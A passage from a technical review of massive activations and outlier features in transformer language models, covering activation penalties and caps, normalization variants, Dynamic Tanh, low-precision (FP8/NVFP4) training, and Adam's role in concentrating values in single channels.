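The noise experiment shows that the weights alone can produce massive activations, but not that these activations have no function. Almost any token becomes a spike token if it comes first in a text, so a model that uses its massive activations as a constant would also produce them from noise. The successful training runs with the penalty are much stronger evidence that GPT-2 can work without massive activations.

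### Hard limits

Qiu and colleagues capped the residual stream instead. In their models with two billion weights, any activation beyond a limit was set back to that limit throughout training:

| Attention | Limit | Final loss | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | None | 1.964 | |
| Standard | 1,000 | 1.970 | +0.006 |
| Standard | 100 | Diverged | |
| Standard | 10 | Diverged | |
| Gated | None | 1.957 | |
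| Gated | 1,000 | 1.958 | +0.001 |
| Gated | 10 | 1.960 | +0.003 |

Qiu and colleagues conclude that the limit disrupts the rescaling that outliers perform, mainly in attention, which would explain why the standard model appears to need values above 100. The results for the gated models support this, since a gate can do the rescaling instead and a limit of 10 did these models almost no harm. The gated model with that limit even had a slightly lower loss than the standard model with no limit.

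A pre-norm model could stay under a limit of 100 and still compute the same function by shrinking its whole residual stream. Dividing the stream by 1,000, for example, would reduce the standard model's largest activation from about 6,000 to about 6. Training diverged under the limit even though such a solution existed, so the divergence is weaker evidence than it seems that models need extreme values.

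A likely reason is that an ordinary cap passes back no gradient from the values it cuts off. The blocks that produce those values get no signal to produce smaller ones, and the gradient in that channel also disappears for all earlier blocks. Liang and colleagues' penalty, by contrast, pushes the largest values down hardest. This would explain how GPT-2 models without gates trained well with no activation above 20, while Qiu and colleagues' models failed with a cap of 100. It is still a guess, because nobody in these studies tried both a cap and a penalty on the same model. The models also differ in their feed-forward blocks, and Qiu and colleagues used a high learning rate of 0.0043. Nrusimha and colleagues' limits, which did little harm, applied to the normalized inputs of each multiplication and not to the residual stream, and their learning rate was about 29 times lower than Qiu and colleagues'.

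### Normalizing what each block adds

Sandwich normalization limits the residual stream less directly. It keeps the RMSNorm before each block and adds another one after it:

hᵢ₊₁ = hᵢ + RMSNorm(Fᵢ(RMSNorm(hᵢ)))

Before the learned scale factors are applied, the squares of a block's normalized output always add up to d, the number of channels. With 4,096 channels, a block can add 1 to every channel, or 64 to one channel and 0 to the rest. A standard block has no such limit and can add 2,622 to one channel without reducing what it adds to the others.

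Shangwen Sun and colleagues compared this design with the standard one in models with seven billion weights:

| Design | Perplexity | Sink ratio | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard pre-norm | 10.1 | 46.0% | 3,818 |
| Sandwich normalization | 9.8 | 44.7% | 520 |
| Sandwich, with only queries and keys normalized on the way in | 10.0 | 42.0% | 92 |
| Dynamic Tanh | 10.0 | 61.0% | 153 |

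Sandwich normalization made the largest activation seven times smaller, kept nearly all the sinks and slightly improved perplexity. In the third design, the attention block normalizes its queries and keys instead of its whole input, and massive activations almost disappeared. Shangwen Sun and colleagues infer that massive activations exist mainly to influence queries and keys. However, 42% of heads still had a sink, so if they are right, heads must have another way to form one.

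The second normalization does not reliably limit activations, because its learned scale factors can enlarge a channel again. Google's Gemma 3 models normalize both before and after each block, yet Owen and colleagues found activations too large for fp16, whose maximum is about 65,500. They cite an investigation that traced the problem to the normalization at the block's output. The same design can therefore produce a peak of 520 or one in the hundreds of thousands, depending on the learned scale factors.

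### Replacing normalization with Dynamic Tanh

Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers without Normalization*, removed normalization altogether. They had noticed that normalization layers in trained transformers leave most values in proportion but compress the extreme ones, so that a plot of output against input looks like an S. The function tanh has the same shape, and their replacement, Dynamic Tanh, is

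DyT(x) = γ tanh(αx) + β

where α is a single learned number and γ and β are learned for each channel. They compare the compression to the saturation of biological neurons, whose response levels off when the input is strong.

Dynamic Tanh transforms each activation separately, so a large one doesn't affect the others. If α = 0.5 and a token has one activation of 2,622 and others of 0.2, tanh maps the large one to 1 and the others to 0.1, whereas RMSNorm would shrink the others to 0.005. In a Llama model, a massive activation produces a constant key by making the rest of its vector negligible in this way, which it can't do under Dynamic Tanh.

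Dynamic Tanh also puts no penalty on the residual stream. An activation can grow from 10 to 10,000 with little effect on the next block, so growth is restricted no more than in a standard model. Even so, the largest activation with Dynamic Tanh was 153 in Shangwen Sun and colleagues' model, 73 in Qiu and colleagues' and 47 in Owen and colleagues', where the standard model had 1,416. Like the results with gates, this suggests that extreme values develop only when they are useful to the model as well as unpenalized.

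Attention sinks persisted in models without massive activations. The sink ratio rose to 61.0% in Shangwen Sun and colleagues' model, which still used the first token as a stable reference point. Attention also remained concentrated in Owen and colleagues' model, though less than in their standard model. Massive activations are therefore only one of the ways a model can form a sink.

### Does Dynamic Tanh make models worse?

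The studies agree that Dynamic Tanh removes massive activations but not on what it costs. Verma (2026), in *When Does Removing LayerNorm Help?*, found that it can improve a model or harm it, depending on the amount of training data:

| Study | Weights | Training tokens | Tokens per weight | Effect of Dynamic Tanh |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhu and colleagues | 7B to 70B | 200 billion | 3 to 29 | Loss higher by 0 to 0.01 |
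| Shangwen Sun and colleagues | 7B | 100 billion | 14 | Perplexity 10.0 instead of 10.1 |
| Owen and colleagues | 1B | 100 billion | 100 | Accuracy 49.9% instead of 50.3% |
| Qiu and colleagues | 2B | 120 billion | 60 | Loss higher by 0.259 |
| Verma | 64M | 1 to 118 million | 0.02 to 1.8 | Loss 27.3% lower to 18.8% higher |

A difference of 0.259 in loss means about 30% higher perplexity, so Qiu and colleagues' result is far outside the range found in the other large studies.

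The learning rate may explain much of it. Qiu and colleagues trained their standard model at 0.0043, but with Dynamic Tanh the model converged only at 0.0005, the lowest rate they tried. Shangwen Sun and colleagues trained both of their models at 0.0003. So Dynamic Tanh may match a standard model at low rates and fall behind when the standard model can use a higher one. Qiu and colleagues don't report results for their standard model at 0.0005 or their Dynamic Tanh model at a still lower rate, either of which would test this.

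Results also depend on initial settings. For language models, Zhu and colleagues add a learned number that scales the embeddings and adjust the starting value of α. Owen and colleagues did both and still found that most initial weight sizes gave drastically worse results. Qiu and colleagues describe a search over learning rates but not over these settings.

They think Dynamic Tanh removes the model's ability to use an outlier to rescale a vector, and they tested this by adding gates. Gated attention shrank the gap to the matching standard model from 0.259 to 0.084, and another gate after each Dynamic Tanh shrank it to 0.018. But the gates also let the model train at a learning rate of 0.002, four times the earlier rate, so the improvement could come from restored rescaling or from the higher learning rate. Shangwen Sun and colleagues' model had no gates and lost no performance, which is hard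 to explain if rescaling is essential.

Verma studied much smaller training sets. With a million tokens, the standard 64-million-parameter model memorized its training text, and Dynamic Tanh reduced the loss on new text from 9.38 to 6.82. With 118 million tokens, memorization was less of a problem, and Dynamic Tanh raised the loss from 3.63 to 4.31. The first result resembles Merity and colleagues' finding that a penalty on activity helps when data is scarce.

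Verma attributes both effects to saturation, the share of values on the flat part of the tanh curve. A control experiment supports this, since a straight line cut off at fixed limits produced the same pattern as tanh. Other results fit less well. Dynamic Tanh did the most harm with 118 million tokens, where saturation was only 23%, compared with 49% with a million tokens. A larger α also reduced the harm, although it makes tanh flatten at smaller inputs and so should increase saturation unless training shrinks those inputs.

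The amount of training data does not explain why the larger studies disagree, since Owen and colleagues trained on more tokens per weight than Qiu and colleagues and lost far less. Chance may play a part. In Verma's small Llama-type models, two of six runs with Dynamic Tanh never improved on their starting loss. In a further test with three runs per design, replacing SwiGLU with a GELU-based gate was the only change that let all three converge. The other Llama-type models in the table are much larger, and most of them trained normally with Dynamic Tanh.

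Dynamic Tanh may also reduce accuracy by more than the small loss Owen and colleagues found. They brought accuracy back to 50.3% by combining Dynamic Tanh with a method that rescales the weights during training, but the standard model reached 52.5% with the same rescaling, about two points higher.

Current evidence suggests that a language model can lose its massive activations without performing worse. This happened in GPT-2 models trained with a penalty on activations and in seven-billion-parameter models with sandwich normalization. Removing normalization is a riskier way to eliminate massive activations.

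### How these charges differ from a metabolic one

The closest equivalent of a neuron's energy use is a penalty on the sum of the activations' magnitudes. None of the penalties above has that form. The difference is clear from two vectors with 4,096 channels and the same Euclidean length, 64. One has a single activation of 64 and zeros elsewhere. In the other, half of the activations are 1 and half are −1.

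| Charge or limit | One activation of 64 | 4,096 activations of ±1 |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of magnitudes, as for firing rates | 64 | 4,096 |
| Length (Merity and colleagues) | 64 | 64 |
| Kurtosis (Nrusimha and colleagues) | About 4,096 | 1 |
| Average fourth power (Liang and colleagues) | 50.6 | 0.012 |
| Cap at 10 (Qiu and colleagues) | Cut to 10 | Unchanged |
| Sum of squares, fixed by sandwich normalization | 4,096 | 4,096 |

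As in the rotation example, a penalty based on metabolic energy use favors the single spike, whereas Liang and colleagues' penalty is 4,096 times larger for the spike than for the spread-out vector. Their experiment shows that a language model can do without extreme values when they are penalized, but it doesn't show that a penalty based on the brain's energy use would have removed them.

Like the brain's limited energy supply, sandwich normalization imposes a fixed budget, so a block that puts more into one channel has less for the rest. But a block has to use its whole budget at every token, whereas a neuron with nothing to signal can save energy by staying silent. A cap corresponds to a neuron's maximum firing rate and does not penalize activations below it.

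A penalty on the sum of activation magnitudes would probably still shrink massive activations, because most of their size adds almost nothing to the next block's input. But in LLaMA2-7B they make up only about 0.16% of that sum on a text of 4,096 tokens, so making the model's millions of ordinary activations smaller or sparser would reduce the penalty far more.

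## Training in 8-bit and 4-bit arithmetic, from 2024

Liang and colleagues added a penalty for large activations to the training loss. Low-precision arithmetic may discourage them without an explicit penalty. When a network computes in 8 or 4 bits from its first training step, outliers make its predictions worse while it is still learning. Training might then favor smaller activations, much as a limited energy supply favors neurons that fire less.

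### Ranges and scales

A number format cannot represent values above its maximum. Some of Gemma 3's activations exceed the float16 (fp16) maximum of about 65,500. According to Owen and colleagues, these values turned into infinities when people ran or fine-tuned the models in fp16, and the gradients turned into NaN, the code for an undefined result. Chen and colleagues measured a peak of 696,320 in Gemma 3 27B, more than ten times the fp16 maximum. bfloat16 reaches about 3 × 10³⁸, so a model trained in it does not run into this limit.

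8-bit floating-point formats can represent far fewer values than 16-bit formats. E4M3, which suits activations, has four exponent bits, three fraction bits and a maximum value of 448. E5M2 has a wider range but only two fraction bits.

To extend the range, engineers divide each group of values by a scale that brings the largest to the format's maximum, as they do in whole-number quantization. If all of LLaMA2-7B's activations share one scale in E4M3, that scale is 2,622 / 448, or about 5.9. The median activation of 0.2 becomes 0.034, which E4M3 stores with an error of at most about 6%. In whole-number 8-bit arithmetic with a single scale, the median rounds to zero. Floating-point formats can represent a wider spread of values because they space them more finely near zero.

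This tolerance has a limit. GPT-2 medium reached a peak of 24,563 in standard training, so its values must be divided by 55 to fit in E4M3. At that scale, E4M3 stores 0.2 as 0.21 and rounds values smaller than about 0.05 in magnitude to zero.

### One group of 16 values

The 4-bit formats have only eight magnitudes, so they depend much more on the scale. NVIDIA's *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* (2025) sets the scale for each NVFP4 group of 16 neighboring channels so that the largest magnitude becomes 6.

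Take a group whose largest value is 1.2. The scale is 1.2 / 6 = 0.2. A value of 0.9 becomes 4.5, rounds to 4 and comes back as 0.8. If one of the other values in the group is an outlier of 12, the scale rises to 2, so 0.9 becomes 0.45, rounds to 0.5 and comes back as 1.0. With an outlier of 60, the scale is 10 and 0.9 rounds to zero. The table shows five of the 16 values:

| Original value | No outlier | With an outlier of 12 | With an outlier of 60 |
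|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.0 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0.8 | 1.0 | 0 |
| −0.55 | −0.6 | −1.0 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.06 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 |

(The calculation ignores the rounding of the scale itself, which NVFP4 stores in E4M3, and a second scale for the whole grid.)

Quantization preserves the outlier, and only its neighbors lose accuracy. Scaled values below 0.25 round to zero, so a value is lost if it is less than 0.25 / 6, or 1/24, of the largest in its group. In this example, any outlier above 28.8 makes all 15 neighbors round to zero. Growing from 60 to 6,000 then does no further damage, because the neighbors are already zero.

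MXFP4 loses more precision than NVFP4 because its groups are twice as large and its scales must be powers of two. For an outlier of 60, the scale rounds up from 10 to 16, so the outlier becomes 64 and every value below 4 in its group becomes zero. NVIDIA trained a model with eight billion weights in both formats. Compared with 16-bit training, the loss was about 1.5% higher with NVFP4 and 2.5% higher with MXFP4. MXFP4 needed 36% more training text to match NVFP4's loss.

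### 8-bit training without safeguards

Liang and colleagues trained GPT-2 models in 8-bit arithmetic with little protection against its errors. They used one scale for each whole grid of numbers and set it from the largest values in only the last 16 steps, so an activation larger than all recent ones fell outside the range. They also ran the normalization layers and the final prediction layer in 8 bits, which most engineers avoid.

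Standard 8-bit training failed at all six model sizes tested, from 124 million to seven billion weights. GPT-2 medium ended with a perplexity of 127.34. With a penalty on large activations, the same model reached 15.64 in 8 bits, close to its 15.18 in 16 bits. The penalty lowered the largest model's perplexity from 67.12 to 12.02. Training with the penalty in 8 bits was also 36% faster than training in 16 bits.

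GPT-2 medium had already collapsed in 16-bit training, so its failure is not entirely due to rounding. The smallest model had trained normally in 16 bits and so gives a cleaner comparison. Liang and colleagues also trained it with two changes to attention, the learned keys and values described earlier and a learned scaling factor that depends on the context:

| Design, 124 million weights | Largest activation | Perplexity, 16-bit | Perplexity, 8-bit | Increase |
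|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 823 | 20.04 | 169.81 | 747% |
| Learned keys and values | 163 | 19.79 | 24.93 | 26% |
| Learned scaling factor | 135 | 19.34 | 23.81 | 23% |
| Penalty on large activations | 17 | 18.68 | 19.26 | 3% |

Rounding did more damage when the largest activation was larger, so it put the models with outliers at a serious disadvantage. Yet the standard models did not learn to avoid this damage, and their training broke down.

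One likely reason is that the gradient contains almost no information about the damage. Write X̂ and Ŵ for the rounded activations and weights. A block computes Y = X̂Ŵ, and training then needs to know how the loss changes with X and W. In the usual method, which Dong, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Dissecting Outlier Dynamics in LLM NVFP4 Pretraining*, also follow, the formulas are those of an ordinary multiplication:

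dX = dY Ŵᵀ
dW = X̂ᵀ dY

Here dY, dX and dW are the gradients for Y, X and W. A complete derivative for an outlier would have another term, because raising the outlier also raises its group's scale, which changes the rounding of its neighbors. The formula for dX omits this term, so it provides no signal to shrink an outlier that has made 15 neighboring values round to zero.

The second formula also implies that if rounding turns an activation into zero, the weights that multiply it get no gradient from that token. A network may therefore learn to rely on other channels and leave the outlier in place.

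### Smaller groups and higher-precision exceptions

Engineers have mostly dealt with the problem by protecting the computation from outliers. The best-known example of 8-bit training is DeepSeek-V3, a large Chinese open model from December 2024, whose developers also named outliers as an obstacle. According to Liang and colleagues, the developers kept the embeddings, normalization layers and final prediction layer in 16 or 32 bits, and gave small groups of values their own scales. NVIDIA's 8-bit comparison model follows the same approach, with one scale for every 128 channels of a token.

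Smaller groups greatly reduce the number of values that a massive activation can harm. For one massive activation in LLaMA2-7B, on a text of 4,096 tokens, the numbers are:

| Values that share a scale | Neighbors exposed to the massive activation |
|---|---|
| The whole grid | 16.8 million |
| One token | 4,095 |
| 128 channels of a token | 127 |
| 32 channels of a token (MXFP4) | 31 |
| 16 channels of a token (NVFP4) | 15 |

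Quantization does little further damage to most of those last 15 neighbors, because RMSNorm has already shrunk the rest of the spike token's vector to about 0.004. LLaMA2-7B's two channels with massive activations fall into different groups of 16, so at most 30 of the token's other 4,094 values are affected. An outlier feature does more harm because it affects 15 other channels for most tokens in every text.

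NVIDIA's 4-bit recipe adds more safeguards. The company trained a model with 12 billion weights on 10 trillion tokens and compared it with an 8-bit version. Training diverged when every multiplication by learned weights ran in 4 bits, so the engineers kept 16% of the layers that do these multiplications in bfloat16, most of them near the end of the network. Attention scores, softmax and normalization also stayed in higher precision. The 4-bit multiplications output 16- or 32-bit results, so a massive activation can stay in the residual stream without being rounded to 4 bits until after normalization.

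Gradients need different rounding from activations, because small errors in one direction add up over many steps. The recipe rounds gradients up or down at random, with probabilities chosen so that the average equals the original value. For example, 0.3 becomes 0.5 with a probability of 60% and 0 otherwise. The engineers also applied small Hadamard rotations to the multiplication that computes the weight gradients. Rotating the inputs of the forward pass made a smaller test model worse.

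With all these measures, the 4-bit model's loss stayed within 1% of the 8-bit model's for most of the training and ended slightly more than 1.5% above it. The 4-bit model scored 62.58% on a hard general-knowledge test, compared with 62.62% for the 8-bit model, but its average on coding tests was 56.67%, compared with 59.52%. Returning to 16 bits for the last 18% of training closed the gap in loss. Most of that gap came from rounding in the forward pass, where outliers cause errors. Only six of the model's 62 blocks use attention, so the results could differ for an ordinary transformer.

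### Outliers during 4-bit training

Dong and colleagues tracked outliers during 4-bit training. They compared Qwen3 models, which use softmax, with models that use gated linear attention, which has no softmax. Early in training, the largest values moved from channel to channel. Later they settled in a small set of channels, which Dong and colleagues call hot channels.

Linear attention produced fewer extreme values overall, but some groups of 16 values still contained sharp peaks. The gate that controls the model's memory was one source. Clearing the memory requires an input of around −120, and keeping its contents requires a large positive input. Gates remove most attention sinks from softmax models, but this gate creates large values of its own, which reached about 350 and persisted throughout training.

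Because the hot channels stay in place, engineers can find them once and correct them from then on. Dong and colleagues computed the rounding error in about 9% of the channels and used it to correct the result of each multiplication. In a model with 1.3 billion weights, the loss was 0.59% above that of 16-bit training, compared with 0.94% for NVIDIA's recipe. Training took about 9% more computing time. *TetraJet-v2* (2025), another recipe for NVFP4 training, also has a step to control outliers.

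In *The Curse and Blessing of Mean Bias in FP4-Quantized LLM Training*, Cao, Huang and colleagues (2026) attribute many of these large values to each channel's average over all tokens. They split every activation into this average and a remainder. Early in training, the largest 0.1% of activations came mostly from the remainder. Late in training, in the deep layers, the average accounted for about 95% of the squared size of the typical large activation.

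A shared nonzero mean makes large values much more common. Suppose a channel's values follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. About one value in 1.7 million exceeds 5 in magnitude if the mean is 0, compared with about one in 44 if the mean is 3.

The average is the same for every token, so the computer does not have to round it together with each token's own information. Cao and colleagues subtract it, round the two parts separately and add the results. They tested this on two Qwen3 designs, in simulated 4-bit training. The table gives the increase in loss over 16-bit training:

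| 4-bit method | 0.6 billion weights | 7 billion weights |
|---|---|---|
| Plain NVFP4 | 2.70% | 1.03% |
| With Hadamard rotation | 2.05% | 1.10% |
| With the average separated | 1.19% | 0.81% |
| With both | 0.94% | Not reported |

Separating the average more than halved the gap in the small model but helped the larger one much less. It lengthened a training step by about 2%, compared with 7 to 8% for rotation.

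The shared average fits outlier features, which are large at most tokens, but not massive activations. A single activation of 2,622 raises its channel's average over 4,096 tokens by only 0.64, so subtracting the average would barely change that activation. But the shared average is nearly constant, like LLaMA2-7B's massive activations, so a network could store it once instead of recreating it at every token.

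### Transformers without residual connections

A residual connection preserves each channel's previous value, so outliers can survive from block to block instead of averaging out. *The Quantization Benefits of Residual-Free Transformers* (Ji, Sabanayagam and colleagues, 2026) removes this connection. Each block's output then replaces the old vector, which makes each new channel a weighted sum of many old values. If no single value dominates, the sum's distribution is close to a bell curve. The paper proves under simplified assumptions that the excess kurtosis (the kurtosis minus 3, which is zero for a bell curve) shrinks in proportion to 1/d.

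They trained models with 24 layers in bfloat16 and rounded them afterwards, using one scale for each grid of activations. The scores are averages over eight tests on which random guessing would give about 35%:

| Model and optimizer | 16-bit | W8A8 | 8-bit weights, 6-bit activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Residual, AdamW | 44.9% | 36.9% | 38.0% |
| Residual, KL Shampoo | 45.2% | 40.2% | 34.8% |
| No residual, KL Shampoo | 43.5% | 42.9% | 41.4% |

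The model without residual connections lost only 0.6 points with 8-bit weights and activations (W8A8), while the standard one fell nearly to chance. But it started from a lower score, and training it requires special initial weights, adjusted attention and a more complex optimizer than AdamW. In Ji and colleagues' setup, training ran at 1.70 steps a second instead of 4.77.

This training had no penalty on large activations and no low-precision arithmetic to discourage them. Even so, the activations stayed close to a bell curve, so these networks, like gated models, are exceptions to the strong form of the hypothesis.

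### Do networks adapt to low precision?

None of these studies shows that low-precision training by itself makes activations smaller. Dong and colleagues saw the largest values decline or level off as their models converged, but this could happen at any precision. A proper test would be to train the same model twice, once in 16 bits and once in 4, and compare the largest activations in the residual stream and the attention sinks.

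Some indirect evidence suggests that training in a format with a narrow range has only a weak effect on whether networks learn to keep their values small. According to Qiu and colleagues, DeepSeek-V3 has massive activations, although its developers trained it largely in 8 bits. They scaled values in small groups, however, which may have removed most of the pressure to keep values small. Ahmadian and colleagues' float16 models also lost more accuracy when rounded after training than their bfloat16 models did. Float16 has the narrower range, so its models should have lost less if a narrow range taught networks to keep their values small, although sensitivity to rounding is an imperfect measure of outliers.

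Quantization-aware training rounds values in the forward pass so that the model's weights can adjust to the errors. Rahman, Taghian Jazi and colleagues (2026), in *Activation Outliers Matter*, applied it to a video generator and to Qwen3-VL, a model that reads text and images, and report that severe outliers still emerged. For Qwen3-VL, the training loss was 0.7% above the 16-bit level with 4-bit weights and 8-bit activations, but 7.23% above it when both were in the 4-bit format MXFP4. Rounding the activations to 4 bits evidently raised the loss much more than rounding the weights did.

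A finished model can recover its accuracy without losing its outliers. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *ReQAT*, worked with R1-Qwen-14B, a model that writes out long solutions to mathematical problems. They rounded its weights, its activations and its stored keys and values to NVFP4. On 120 competition problems, these were the best results for each method:

| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Fine-tuning in 16 bits | 65.46% |
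| Fine-tuning, then rounding to 4 bits | 55.83% |
| Ordinary quantization-aware training | 58.86% |
| ReQAT | 65.94% |

Lee and colleagues traced most of the damage to tokens that the model had predicted with near certainty, such as digits and operators. Rounding rarely changed which of these tokens was most likely, but it made wrong ones more likely, and a single wrong digit can ruin a long calculation. Their method first fine-tunes the model in 16 bits and then trains it with rounding on the same solutions, which directs more of the learning to the near-certain tokens. Before the second stage, it rescales and shifts the keys so that their outliers do less harm.

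The improvement therefore comes from more reliable predictions and better-placed scales, and is not evidence that the network learned smaller activations. The improvement also does not carry over fully to every model. R1-Llama-8B reached 41.85% with ReQAT, compared with 48.75% with 16-bit fine-tuning.

When Nrusimha and colleagues trained with simulated 4-bit rounding, outliers shifted into the weights. This is the closest thing to adaptation, and it shows that rounding can influence where a network's extreme values appear.

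### Rounding error and energy as costs

As the rotation example showed, a metabolic cost depends on the sum of the magnitudes, while rounding error depends on how the smaller values in a group compare with the largest. The following groups of 16 values show how far the two can diverge:

| Group | Sum of magnitudes | Lost in NVFP4 rounding |
|---|---|---|
| Sixteen values of 1 | 16 | Nothing |
| Sixteen values of 1,000 | 16,000 | Nothing |
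| One value of 1,000 and fifteen zeros | 1,000 | Nothing |
| One value of 30 and fifteen of 1 | 45 | The fifteen small values |
| One value of 1,000 and fifteen of 1 | 1,015 | The fifteen small values |

A thousandfold increase in all activity would be ruinous for a brain, but the scale factor absorbs it without adding rounding error. A lone spike among zeros also causes no rounding error. Once an outlier is so large that the other values sharing its scale round to zero, it can grow from 30 to 1,000 without adding error, whereas a neuron's energy use keeps rising with its firing rate. Rounding could therefore discourage moderate outliers, but it has almost no effect on whether a massive activation is 300 or 3,000.

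The cortex's limited energy and the shared scales of NVFP4 can both make strong activity in one place reduce activity elsewhere. By Lennie's estimate, the cortex has enough energy for one neuron to fire 50 times a second for every 311 that stay silent. In NVFP4, an outlier can cause the 15 other values that share its scale to round to zero. This comparison is an inference, and it fails when engineers change the size of the groups. Giving smaller groups their own scales protects more values and so weakens any pressure against the outlier, whereas dividing the cortex's energy budget among smaller groups of neurons would not reduce the energy each spike uses.

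## Why training makes the values large: optimizer, weight decay and gradients, from 2023

Once two channels dominate a token's normalized vector, making them ten times larger hardly changes what the next block receives. In LLaMA2-7B, they would already dominate at about 262 and 155, but training raises them to 2,622 and 1,547. The forward pass does not explain this tenfold increase. Training also involves gradients, an optimizer and weight decay, which depend on the size of these values in other ways.

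An explanation has to cover both why a spike token's vector is so long and why nearly all of its length lies in a few channels. The two values above give the vector a root-mean-square size of about 48. A vector of the same length with equal activations would have about 48 in every channel, and so no massive activation.

### How the values grow

EleutherAI's Pythia models have between 14 million and 12 billion weights, and the group published about 150 checkpoints from the training of each. *Hidden Dynamics of Massive Activations in Transformer Training* tracks the ratio of the largest activation to the median through these checkpoints. Massive activations are absent at the start. In the first and last few layers, the ratio rises quickly, usually peaks within the first 60,000 of 143,000 steps, and then declines. In the middle layers, it rises roughly logarithmically until training ends. One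 formula fits both patterns:

ratio at step t = A e^(−κx) ln x + K, where x = bt + t₀

The curve peaks where its derivative is zero, at x ln x = 1/κ. If κ is close to zero, the peak lies beyond the end of training and the curve looks logarithmic. The formula fits very closely, with an average R² of 0.984 across 188 layers, but its five parameters are fitted separately for each layer, and it does not explain why the values grow.

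The ratio of the largest activation to the median can rise even while the largest activation shrinks. In *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation*, McClendon, Gallego-Feliciano and Saravanos (2026) trained a model with 51 million weights for 40,000 steps. In one layer, the largest activation peaked near step 20,000 and then shrank, but the median shrank faster, so the ratio continued its steady rise to about 400.

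### Why the length lies in single channels

QuaRot rotates the whole residual stream without changing the model's function, so the design makes no channel more important than a random direction that mixes all of them. A large feature should therefore spread over all d channels, with about 1/√d of its size in each.

Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, looked for what breaks the rotational symmetry of the residual stream. Their model had 200 million weights and 1,280 channels, and a typical layer had 20 to 60 channels with values above 6. They measured the kurtosis of each token's vector, which should be about 3 if features point in random directions. The kurtosis was far higher, but fell to almost exactly 3 when they randomly rotated the activations.

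They first suspected normalization, because LayerNorm treats channels individually. Replacing it with an RMSNorm that has one learned scale for the whole vector did not remove the outliers. They then tested whether rounding in 16- or 32-bit arithmetic favors keeping values of different sizes in separate channels. Rotating the trained model's weights barely changed its loss, which is evidence against this explanation.

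In further experiments, Elhage and colleagues built fixed random rotations into the model before training. With one rotation shared by all blocks, outliers disappeared from the residual stream but returned in the coordinates that the blocks used. With a different rotation at every read and write, only small traces of them remained. Both models predicted text as well as the original, so a transformer does not need its large features to line up with channels. The most likely remaining cause was Adam, which scales the step for each weight separately, though they called this conclusion provisional.

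Adam can favor a single channel because a weak but consistent gradient has much more effect when no larger, fluctuating gradient shares its coordinate. Suppose the gradient of one weight is always 0.0001, while the gradient of another alternates between 0.01 and −0.01. Adam divides each weight's average gradient by its typical size, so the first weight moves by about the full learning rate at each step and the second barely moves. If we rotate the two coordinates by 45 degrees, each new weight receives a mixture of both gradients. The average gradient is still tiny, but its typical size is now about 0.007 for both weights, so Adam moves about 70 times more slowly in the consistent gradient's direction.

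Plain gradient descent (SGD) moves each weight in proportion to its gradient, so rotating the coordinate axes doesn't affect how it trains. Caples and Neuhaus used this property to test Adam in *Adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer*. They trained the same 12-million-weight model on children's stories with each optimizer. Excess kurtosis, which is zero for a bell curve, rose above 100 with Adam and stayed near zero with SGD, but SGD needed about 16 times as many steps to reach the same loss. They leave open exactly how Adam aligns features with channels, so the example above is only a plausible mechanism.

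### Adam in rotated coordinates

Kaul, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *From Attention to Activation*, compared more optimizers in GPT-2 models with 130 million weights. All the models in this table use softmax-plus-one and an RMSNorm with a single learned scale. Like Adam, RMSProp divides the gradient by its typical size, but it does not average the gradient itself.

| Optimizer | Perplexity | Kurtosis | Largest activation |
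|---|---|---|---|
| Adam | 26.6 | 140.0 | 432 |
| RMSProp | 27.4 | 70.5 | 302 |
| SGD with momentum, 8 times as many steps | 25.3 | 5.0 | 17.8 |
| SGD without momentum, 8 times as many steps | 33.4 | 3.2 | 13.1 |
| OrthoAdam | 26.8 | 3.0 | 43.5 |

OrthoAdam is their own method, which runs Adam in rotated coordinates. Before training, it draws a random rotation matrix Q for each set of weights. At every step it then

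- rotates the gradient, ḡ = Qg
- updates Adam's running averages m and v from ḡ instead of g
- computes the usual step, s̄ = m / (√v + ε)
- rotates the step back, s = Qᵀs̄, and applies it to the weights.

The model itself is unchanged and needs no rotations after training. OrthoAdam removed the outliers while reaching almost the same perplexity as Adam, which is strong evidence that Adam's separate scaling of each weight helps create them.

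Like the optimizer, learned normalization scales can single out a channel. When Kaul and colleagues gave RMSNorm its usual learned scale for every channel, kurtosis under OrthoAdam rose from 3.0 to 381. Elhage and colleagues had removed those scales but kept Adam, and outliers remained. Either the scales or Adam seems to be enough to produce outliers, so preventing them requires removing both.

Changing the optimizer also has much less effect on the first token than on the rest. In a longer series of runs, Kaul and colleagues measured the largest activation at the first token and at the other tokens, averaged over layers:

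| Attention and optimizer | Perplexity | First token | Other tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax, Adam | 22.9 | 7,018 | 1,015 |
| Softmax, OrthoAdam | 23.1 | 4,285 | 433 |
| Softmax-plus-one, Adam | 22.7 | 1,134 | 968 |
| Softmax-plus-one, OrthoAdam | 22.8 | 318 | 262 |

OrthoAdam alone more than halved the values at other tokens but left a value above 4,000 at the first. Softmax-plus-one alone reduced the value at the first token but not the values at the others. In a Llama-type model of the same size, OrthoAdam alone changed almost nothing (4,623 and 4,686 at the first token), but combining it with softmax-plus-one reduced the value to 161. Adam therefore cannot be the whole reason for massive activations. Something connected with attention makes the first token's vector long, and Adam helps concentrate that length in a few channels.

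The combination also worked in a GPT-2 model with 1.4 billion weights. Rounding its weights to 4 bits raised perplexity from 13.3 to 13.6, compared with a rise from 13.4 to 3,578 in the standard model.

### Learning rates, adaptivity and normalization

He, Noci and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding and Minimising Outlier Features in Transformer Training*, varied the optimizer and the architecture. They measured outlier features with a version of kurtosis that first averages each channel's squared activations over tokens. It is 1 when all channels are equally large and d, the number of channels, when a single channel dominates.

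In a small model, lowering the learning rate from 0.001 to 0.0003 or raising ε, the constant in Adam's denominator, reduced outliers without slowing training. For a weight with a steady gradient of 10⁻⁷, the ratio m / (√v + ε) is 0.91 when ε is 10⁻⁸, but only 0.0099 when ε is 10⁻⁵. A larger ε therefore removes most of the boost that Adam gives to weak, persistent gradients. In a seven-billion-weight model, raising ε reduced peak kurtosis from over 600 to under 10 but made training much slower.

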